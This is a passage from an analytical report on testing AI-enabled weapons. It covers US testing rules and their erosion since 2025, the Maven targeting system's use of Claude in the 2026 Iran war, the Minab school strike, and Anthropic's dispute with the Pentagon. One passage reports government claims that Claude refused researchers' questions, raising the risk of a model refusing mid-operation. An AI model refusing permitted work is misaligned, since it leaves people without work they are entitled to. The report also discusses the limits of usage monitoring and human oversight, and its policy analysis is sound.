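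Scharre also claims that competition can become a race to the bottom on safety even when spending is modest. This matters more for the second duty than the "arms race" label does, because a government can skip a test without spending anything. Talk of an arms race may also help cause a race to the bottom. In the Stag Hunt, a minister who hears every day that the rival is racing may lower their estimate of the chance that it tests from 60% to 40%, which is enough to make skipping the better choice.

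### What is known of Chinese and Russian testing

There is little public evidence about how China and Russia test AI-enabled weapons, and much of it comes from American sources. Scharre quotes the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president and judged in 2021 that both countries "are likely to field" systems with less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. That forecast is now five years old, and the commission wanted the United States to compete harder. Scharre also mentions that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, but this is at best indirect evidence about software.

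More is publicly known about their ambitions. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that both countries have named 2028 to 2030 as the time to begin automating their forces on a large scale. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, though a slogan is poor evidence of what his engineers do. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him to illustrate how large the rewards of an AI race may seem, and in their model states tend to take less care the more they would lose by coming second.

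Evidence that either country reacts to particular American programmes is even harder to find. The target dates could equally be a response to the United States or the result of ordinary planning cycles. The most convincing evidence would be an official record like GAO's account of the American missile defence order of 2002. Governments this secretive are unlikely to publish one, so its absence proves little.

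Some Chinese officers have written about the dangers of AI weapons. Scharre cites Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College among Chinese writers who expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. An army that takes this possibility seriously might want better tests, or it might want to reach that point before its rivals.

The commission's forecast can affect American choices. A planner who believes it will put the chance that China tests fully well below one half, which in the Stag Hunt is a reason to skip testing. The commission instead recommended that the United States test more rigorously and try to persuade rivals that testing is valuable. That advice makes sense if untested weapons mostly fail their owners. Scharre similarly calls reliable systems a strength in the long run.

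### Answering for a rival's choice

If an American boast leads a rival to skip its tests, and the rival's weapon then kills civilians, Premise 6 implies that the United States did something wrong. Regan and Davidovic do not discuss the obvious reply that the rival made its own choice.

The argument for holding the boasting state partly responsible is that it owed some care to civilians, who had no say in either government's decision. If it could foresee that its conduct would put them in more danger, and could easily have avoided this, it should have done so. Blaming it does not excuse the rival, because blame is not a fixed amount to be split between them. If a boast raises the chance that a rival skips its tests from 20% to 50%, the boasting state is responsible for that increase, and the rival is still fully responsible for skipping them.

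But a state that arms against a real threat is like an ambulance driver, who has a good reason to speed but must still watch for pedestrians. The second duty still applies to that state, but as a weaker duty to take reasonable care while doing something legitimate.

The rival's officials also make their own choices. They can read test reports, and they have the same duty to test as anyone else. They could exploit a strong version of the second duty, the duty not to push rivals to skip tests. A government could announce that it will field untested weapons unless its neighbour disarms, and then blame the neighbour for the deaths. The best answer is that the state owes this duty to the civilians, not to the rival, so the rival gains no right to concessions and the state can refuse blackmail while still avoiding needless provocation.

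Holding a state responsible for other governments' choices can also give it an excuse to interfere with them. Jervis cites the Austrian statesman Metternich, who argued that great powers had a duty to supervise smaller ones because a mistake inside one state disturbs its neighbours. A government could use the same argument to justify sabotaging or bombing a rival's laboratory to stop it from fielding an untested weapon. The duty not to push rivals to skip their tests avoids this problem only because it restricts a state's own conduct and gives it no authority over anyone else's.

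The most serious practical objection is that a rival may exploit restraint. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that tests alone gets 1 while its rival gets 5, and the people harmed include civilians the state exists to protect. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive arms differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Regan and Davidovic themselves say that AI makes both conditions hard to meet. This counts against premise 5, which says that a state can reassure its rival without sacrificing too much. However, a state may not need to prove that its motives are peaceful, because in the Stag Hunt it only has to persuade its rival that it is testing its weapons.

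Whether restraint protects anyone depends on which game the states are in. Regardless of what it hears, the rival will skip its tests in a Prisoner's Dilemma and run them if untested weapons would fail their owners. Reassurance therefore saves no civilians in either case, but it can in a Stag Hunt. Governments will seldom know which game they are in, so it matters how much each measure would require them to give up.

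A state loses almost nothing by avoiding boasts in any of the games. Regan and Davidovic call a public commitment to testing a "costly signal", but a government can easily make one and then ignore it. Scharre's example of spending on test ranges and safety research is a better signal, because a state is less likely to pay for these if it means to skip its tests, and they improve its weapons even if no rival notices. Confidence-building measures that reveal technical details carry more risk. A state gives up the most when it reassures a rival by holding back a finished, tested weapon that it needs, so it would want evidence that the rival would respond. The public evidence about China and Russia is not yet good enough to justify holding back such a weapon.

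## American testing rules and the push for speed since 2025

The United States publishes far more than China or Russia about how it tests weapons, so outsiders can judge its record on both duties. Its written rules cover much of the duty to test weapons before use. But since May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has shrunk the office that oversees operational tests and told officials to treat slow approval as a danger in itself.

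### The rules on testing

American law requires operational tests to take place "under realistic combat conditions" and to show whether a weapon suits "typical military users" (statute quoted in Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). A major weapon normally has to go through these tests before full-rate production. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees them, answers to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so the service that wants a weapon isn't the only judge of it.

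The law suits aircraft and missiles, which a factory builds first in small batches and then in quantity. Software has no such shift, so an AI model that its makers update every few months might never reach full-rate production and could avoid operational testing, as missile defence did in 2004.

The Pentagon also has its own policy for weapons with autonomy, Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012, when the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy of this kind, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The 2023 version requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after software changes. A weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get its operator's input before continuing.

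Top civilian and military officials must also review and approve each autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the 2023 version of the guidance created a working group to help them.

According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which weapons need the extra review, although many people, including some inside the Pentagon, believe it bans certain weapons. A weapon is exempt if it attacks only targets chosen by a person, or if it defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack while a person supervises. Patriot in automatic mode would presumably qualify for the second exemption, despite its friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003. Software that only recommends targets doesn't need the review either, so the vehicle-recognition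 system in the worked test programme could reach the troops without one.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when a military need is urgent, and Human Rights Watch criticised the directive's 2023 version for keeping waivers. The review's effect is hard to judge. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

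### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under Pentagon policy since 1974. Other treaties and customary law still bind American forces, and it is better to discover that a weapon is unlawful before buying it in large numbers. Even an urgent waiver under Directive 3000.09 does not remove the legal review.

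The reviewing lawyer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. The lawyer can answer from the design of a rifle, but for target-recognition software the answer depends on how often and where the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Only tests can show that, so a lawyer who reviews the software before they are complete has to guess at part of the answer.

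### The cut to the operational test office

Hegseth ordered the reorganisation of DOT&E in a memo dated 27 May 2025 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Published estimates of the staff cut range from about half to 74%. The best figure comes from GAO's auditors, who read the memo and found that it reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a 76% cut (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The lower estimates probably count people working in the office, including military staff, instead of authorised civilian posts. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts.

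Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that he told the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions", so the tests the law requires were supposed to continue. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees then fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cut doesn't explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished their tests and others had merged or ended. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, often outside their fields, and that they had too little expertise in electronic warfare. That expertise matters because jamming is one of the main defences against drones. The reorganisation also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, though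 it created new units for cyber and space.

*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Pentagon removed the people most likely to find such a fault.

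The testing law has not changed, as Hegseth's defenders can fairly point out, but more and more weapons take a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition, which falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned that the armed services could use the fast route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding these programmes to the office's mandate. That would do more to protect testing than restoring the lost posts alone.

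### The January 2026 strategy

In November 2025, Hegseth said that he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He would accept more failures in buying weapons so that troops would not have to fight without them. This trade makes sense when a failure means a cancelled contract, but a failure discovered only in combat adds to the operational risk he wanted to reduce.

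He applied the same thinking to AI in a strategy dated 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for military contractors, lists its main provisions. One heading is "speed wins". Officials must report monthly on how fast seven leading projects are deploying AI, and suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification as possible "blockers".

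The 30-day target is a criterion for choosing suppliers, and much of the use will be office work, where an error such as a bad meeting summary does little harm. One of the seven projects, for example, offers commercial models to about 3 million civilian and military staff. But 30 days is very short for testing a model used in targeting. The hypothetical army in the worked test programme flies 20 missions a day, so it could complete 600 in that time if it began on the day of release. Even with no failures, those missions could show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 200, and by then the supplier might have another model ready.

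The senior review of autonomous weapons and the American requirement for legal reviews are both Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board's power to waive "non-statutory" requirements appears to cover both, unless the directive's own rules on waivers take precedence. Neither Holland & Knight nor War on the Rocks, a defence website that has examined the strategy's results, mentions a case in which the board waived either.

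Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting that some military AI would misbehave. But he had just been complaining about slow committees, so he may have meant agreement between offices. This ambiguity is unfortunate because foreign governments will read the speech.

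Orders to hurry have not always worked. The Pentagon missed the July 2026 deadline for the leading projects' first demonstrations, according to War on the Rocks.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It directs security agencies to adopt AI faster but also sets a standard for assurance, meaning evidence that a system will do what it should. The AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

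*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) contains separate assessments by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He takes this standard to mean that agencies test AI before deployment, monitor it in use and can cut it off when it goes wrong. The memorandum also provides for independent evaluation, standard test methods and a dedicated test range.

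Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 to reporters when he worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change between the Biden memorandum and the one that replaced it. He doubts that people will trust the White House to carry out the new memorandum's parts about responsibility.

The standard is a quite demanding version of the first duty, to test AI weapons before use. By Nguyen's account, "robust" means that a system holds up beyond the conditions its makers expected, and a limited set of test missions cannot establish that. An agency would need many skilled testers to come close to meeting the standard. War on the Rocks points out that the memorandum required agencies to deploy new models within a month but named no office to do the testing and directed no money to it.

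The memorandum also changes who does the testing. Under Biden, AI companies could volunteer their most advanced models for tests by a civilian standards institute. Security agencies will now do the testing in-house. Their testers should know more about military missions, but they will work for organisations that have been ordered to move quickly. A separate clause, which followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, ends contracts with suppliers that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their models.

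The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Horowitz thought an update sensible, given how far the technology had advanced. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, a confusion that also affects which weapons get the senior review. The Pentagon appears not to have announced a new version by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or revised the directive quietly, so it is unclear whether the required tests and reviews have changed.

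### Faster approval for weapons against drones

In late September 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons that stop drones. The need was real because unidentified drones had been flying over American bases, sometimes in coordinated swarms. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers should generally complete a legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and may give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

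Ten days may be enough for a lawyer who has a full set of test results, and the period begins only when the necessary information arrives. But people under pressure may settle for less information. Reusing old data can be reasonable or reckless, depending on what counts as comparable. A jammer that worked safely at a desert base may disrupt a hospital's radios in a city. The memorandum handles this well for weapons safety reviews, because it lets a service skip a repeat review only if the system, its configuration and its use are all the same and no material change has created a new risk.

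Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and send it to the task force that coordinates defences against drones. The correction also removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular Pentagon lawyer. Spokespeople did not immediately explain the changes.

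Recording the harm caused by delay is a good idea, because otherwise nobody is held responsible when a drone kills a soldier while paperwork is pending. But neither account mentions a similar record for the risk of approving a weapon too early. An official who refuses approval has to explain why to a task force that wants the weapon in use, and may find it much easier to say yes. The announcement does add that the policy does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

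### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build up drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027.

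Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the nearer deadlines set in a memo of 30 November. The planners were to send instructions to the forces by 4 December 2026, discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, and give the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. They added that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not legislate.

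The main issue for the duty to test AI weapons before use is who will test the command's weapons. The National Law Review describes section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. The section would create a very similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. In the autumn it was still only a Senate proposal. If it became law, the command would judge weapons that its own commander was under orders to field quickly.

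That isn't unusual in itself, because the armed services already run operational tests on their own weapons. But an independent office, DOT&E, oversees those tests and can disagree with the services in front of Congress. If the new command gets test authority while DOT&E has too few people to check its work, the arrangement loses its main safeguard. A shared command could also improve testing by paying for one good range with realistic jamming instead of leaving each service to improvise.

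Others want Congress to use the same bill to impose limits. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, calls on Congress to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations as the military develops AI.

### GAO's review of ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included systems that identify targets automatically, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way.

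KJZZ, which carried NPR's report on the review, gives some of the answers:

| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI principles | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The six that had identified risks are not necessarily the worst, because a good test programme finds risks, and it would be more worrying if the other four had never looked for them.

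The three "don't know" answers are harder to excuse, because engineers have to build monitoring into a system before deployment. But GAO selected the projects, so they may not be typical. Even in a random sample, three out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of the Pentagon's AI projects. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own work and did not measure how well the systems performed.

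The evidence on staffing is stronger because it covers the whole department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so at least some of these problems began before Hegseth took office.

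GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while a reorganisation continued. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR that the principles are only a memo. Project managers can ignore a memo more safely than a formal instruction.

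### The case for speed and the critics' reply

Slow approval can leave a military without useful weapons for years. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites the Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and flew the helicopter a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. By contrast, the LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from an Iranian design, went from contract to combat in less than a year. Steckler also warns that a country that waits for a major war before adapting may have no time left to do so.

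The Fire Scout offers mixed evidence for less testing, though. Even after all that assessment, a series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give up the aircraft. With a quicker programme, the accidents might have happened earlier, or the Navy might have ended the project sooner and saved money.

Hegseth's supporters also cite competition with rivals. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has argued that the West has lost its power to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. The Brennan Center, which quotes him, notes that companies like his have a financial stake in the rules they help shape. He may still be right, but his argument is at least as much about bureaucracy as about testing.

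Much of the delay comes from steps that have little to do with testing whether a weapon works. War on the Rocks reports that permission to connect a system to a government network can take 12 to 18 months, long enough for several new versions of an AI model to appear. Officials also wait for radio frequencies, contracts and security clearances. Speeding up these steps, as parts of the counter-drone memorandum do, would not breach the duty to test AI weapons before use.

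Testing can also be made faster without making it less rigorous. GAO wants testers to help plan a programme from the start and to run repeated small tests as the design changes, partly on a digital twin, a computer model that engineers keep matched to the real system. It made 13 recommendations of this kind, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. This approach could reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it needs more testers early on, and the Pentagon has been cutting their number.

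The critics' main reply is that untested systems will slow adoption, because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. War on the Rocks argues that when nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. Steckler reports that during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This is a single anecdote from one official, and Steckler blames missing doctrine and training more than missing tests. Still, a good test report would probably have helped the captain.

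The argument that soldiers won't adopt untested tools has a weakness, because people also trust machines too much. Patriot crews did, and the same article in War on the Rocks warns that a language model's fluent answers, complete with precise coordinates, may invite too much deference. If soldiers reliably refused untested tools, the Pentagon's haste would leave it with unused software, and few civilians would suffer. It would be worse if soldiers accepted a bad tool because its answers sounded confident. Tests are therefore needed most when users aren't complaining, which makes the case for testing stronger than the claim about adoption suggests.

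### How the record measures up

The United States' written rules on testing AI weapons before use are still stronger than its recent rhetoric implies. The testing statute and the legal review remain in place, and the June memorandum sets a high standard. There is no public case since 2025 of an American AI-enabled weapon harming people because the Pentagon skipped a particular test under these policies. But a state cannot meet its duty to test with rules alone. The United States has cut the staff who would apply them, allowed more weapons to take a route with less independent oversight, and given officials more reason to fear delay than error. These changes have made breaches more likely and harder to detect.

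Some of this would be easy to fix. Congress could extend DOT&E's mandate to cover the fast acquisition route, and the Pentagon could fill the seven vacant posts for responsible AI, which would cost very little beside a $1 trillion budget. Neither step would delay getting working drones to soldiers.

The American record is poorer on the second duty, not pushing rivals to skip their tests. Regan and Davidovic ask for restrained language, and "speed wins" is close to the opposite, as is Hegseth's remark in the SpaceX speech that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future". He was partly addressing his own officials, and it takes blunt language to move a large bureaucracy. But he could have been just as blunt about slow contracts without describing a race, and he could have announced more money for test ranges on the same day.

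Actions probably matter more than the slogan. A Chinese planner estimating whether the United States tests its AI-enabled weapons can read that the Pentagon removed most of its test office's civilian posts. In the Stag Hunt, where each state tests only if it thinks the other probably will, that news is a reason to skip tests. But the planner might also conclude that American weapons will be unreliable, so there is no need to hurry.

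There is no good public evidence that China or Russia has responded by testing less, and none of these accounts of the American policies describes such a case. Both countries' 2028 to 2030 targets for automating their forces were already public in 2024, so the January 2026 strategy cannot have prompted them. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. That is a response to military AI in general, and it gives the United States another reason to test its systems against deliberate deception.

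The American record gives some support to premise 4, with the United States as the state that feels threatened. Its defence secretary spoke of a race and, in the same week, issued a strategy that treats testing as a possible obstacle for a board to remove. Neither is an official record that a particular test was cut because of a rival. The cut to the test office is even weaker evidence, because Hegseth justified it mainly by savings and efficiency. Budgets and schedules had similarly driven the cuts to the V-22's tests.

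## Maven, Claude and the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners prepared targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The day before the attack, the Pentagon had begun to cut ties with Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that models like Claude were too unreliable for that.

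### From imagery to a target list

The Pentagon has been developing Maven since 2017. For most of that time its AI was computer vision, which picks out objects in pictures, and Steckler notes that language models were added only recently. Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, and officers use it to choose targets and direct forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation.

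TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting, says that analysts reviewed satellite photographs and drone footage in Maven. The data then went to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for senior officers. For example, a vision model might label a shape as a missile launcher, and a language model could connect that label with written intelligence about the unit that owns the launcher.

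People still decide whether to strike. The military calls the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain", and intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part. Maven comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews. It recommends targets but doesn't carry out attacks, so it isn't an autonomous weapon and doesn't need the Pentagon's senior review for such weapons. But it is an AI-enabled weapon by Regan and Davidovic's definition, because it shapes what the reviewers know about each target. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

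### Speed and accuracy

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pentagon data put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how many of the targets Claude had any part in choosing, or how often the missiles hit what planners thought was there.

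A much higher figure, 5,000 targets a day, refers to capacity. Steckler reports that, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude then raised it to 5,000. Nobody has published how the agency measured this, and the average pace of the war was far lower.

Palantir's Shyam Sankar makes a similar claim in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. He says planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At about 14 seconds per strike, that person cannot study each site, although other people review the list afterwards.

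There is much less public evidence on accuracy. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, so Maven's error rate was two and a half times as high. Maven could still have been useful, because software that scans everything can point analysts to places they wouldn't have had time to check.

The 2024 result apparently covers only Maven's computer vision, which may have improved greatly since then. A single percentage also doesn't separate the real targets Maven missed from the harmless objects it flagged, and the second kind of mistake gets civilians killed.

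No public test covers the combination of vision software, language model and staff that the Pentagon used in the war. War on the Rocks says the department has no independent way to measure whether the gap with human analysts has closed, and relies on benchmarks from its suppliers. It also cites HalluLens, a general benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those percentages are a poor guide to how often Claude misled anyone, because a model in Maven has a different task, working from intelligence it is given. The Pentagon may have better results that it keeps secret.

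The claim of 5,000 targets a day also matters for the second duty, which is not to push rivals to skip their tests. A Chinese planner can't check the figure either, and may decide it is safest to believe it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

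In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission said the country had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission's report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility or published its own investigation. Most public information about the investigation comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said the military's main database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that an analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system that did not feed the database.

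The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image of the football pitch, unless the staff's images were older or less clear. The published report may resolve this.

The officials also blamed haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets. Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

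Some Central Command staff allegedly relied on Maven too much. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar calls the account of over-reliance inaccurate. He thinks human error is likely but defers to the final report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in this strike.

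There is no public evidence that Maven's vision software misidentified the school or that Claude played any part in choosing it. Maven did include the mislabelled site in the list of recommended targets for the first day. The wrong label for the Minab site was already in the database, whereas Patriot's computer made its own wrong classifications in 2003. Staff may have missed the error because they thought the software was checking for it. People working more slowly from the same database could have made the same mistake, but they would have had more time to notice the football pitch at the site.

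To expose this weakness, testers could plant out-of-date records among the real ones, have the whole staff work at wartime speed, and count how many of the planted sites reach the final list. More tests of object recognition would not have exposed it. Even a low error rate matters, because if only 1 record in 500 were as wrong as Minab's, a list of 1,000 targets would contain two such records. Planting records would also show whether staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Nobody has said publicly whether the Pentagon ran a test with planted records.

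Palantir added that check within months of the strike. According to a person familiar with the work, the new software re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies. A good test before the war might have prompted Palantir to add it earlier. Staff could come to rely too much on the new check as well, so it needs the same kind of test.

### The dispute over terms of use

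Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes".

Amodei said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Anthropic reportedly made a pitch in a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms. But he objected to using today's leading models to power fully autonomous weapons, because they are "simply not reliable enough" and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. Transformer supports him by pointing to Waymo's driverless taxis, which work only in carefully mapped places and after years of data collection and supervised trials. Nobody has collected such data or run such trials for a general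 language model in battle.

Anthropic was in effect asserting an operating limit for its own product, which a manufacturer is well placed to do. But the limit still allowed Claude to work on target lists. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, it is safe in Maven only when people later in the process catch its mistakes. There is serious doubt that they had time to do so in the first days of the war.

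NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government should decide how it fights because it answers to voters, Congress and the courts, while a company answers to its owners. War on the Rocks, which strongly criticizes the Pentagon's weak testing, agrees that leaving such policy to private firms is problematic.

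There is also the practical argument that a model refusing in the middle of a battle could get people killed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court about an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and about a possible operation that Anthropic said would break its terms of use.

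However, a use can be lawful in general and still be beyond what a model can do. The Pentagon's legal review of an AI weapon already depends on test results, so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. If the Pentagon had promised to use Claude only where independent tests had shown that it worked, that promise would have ruled out most of what worried Amodei without letting a company set policy.

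On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms from hostile countries. The military had six months to replace Claude and was still using it when it attacked Iran the next day.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, under which nobody will use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI relies partly on engineering to enforce this. Its models run only in data centres, not inside weapons, and a weapon that must decide in real time cannot depend on a link the enemy may cut. OpenAI also runs software that monitors how customers use its models. These measures may protect people better than a promise on paper, and the company remains involved.

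Critics quoted by Transformer reply that a model in a data centre can do most of the work that leads up to an attack, and that the monitoring software could not detect whether a person had reviewed that work. The agreement also requires human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it. The Pentagon can change its own policy, and in June Trump ordered it to revise the directive on autonomous weapons.

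### What the courts and Congress have done

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Lin found the supply chain risk designation invalid under the first law and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out.

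On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers "any person". The majority held that the second law requires no hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the second law as requiring malice too.

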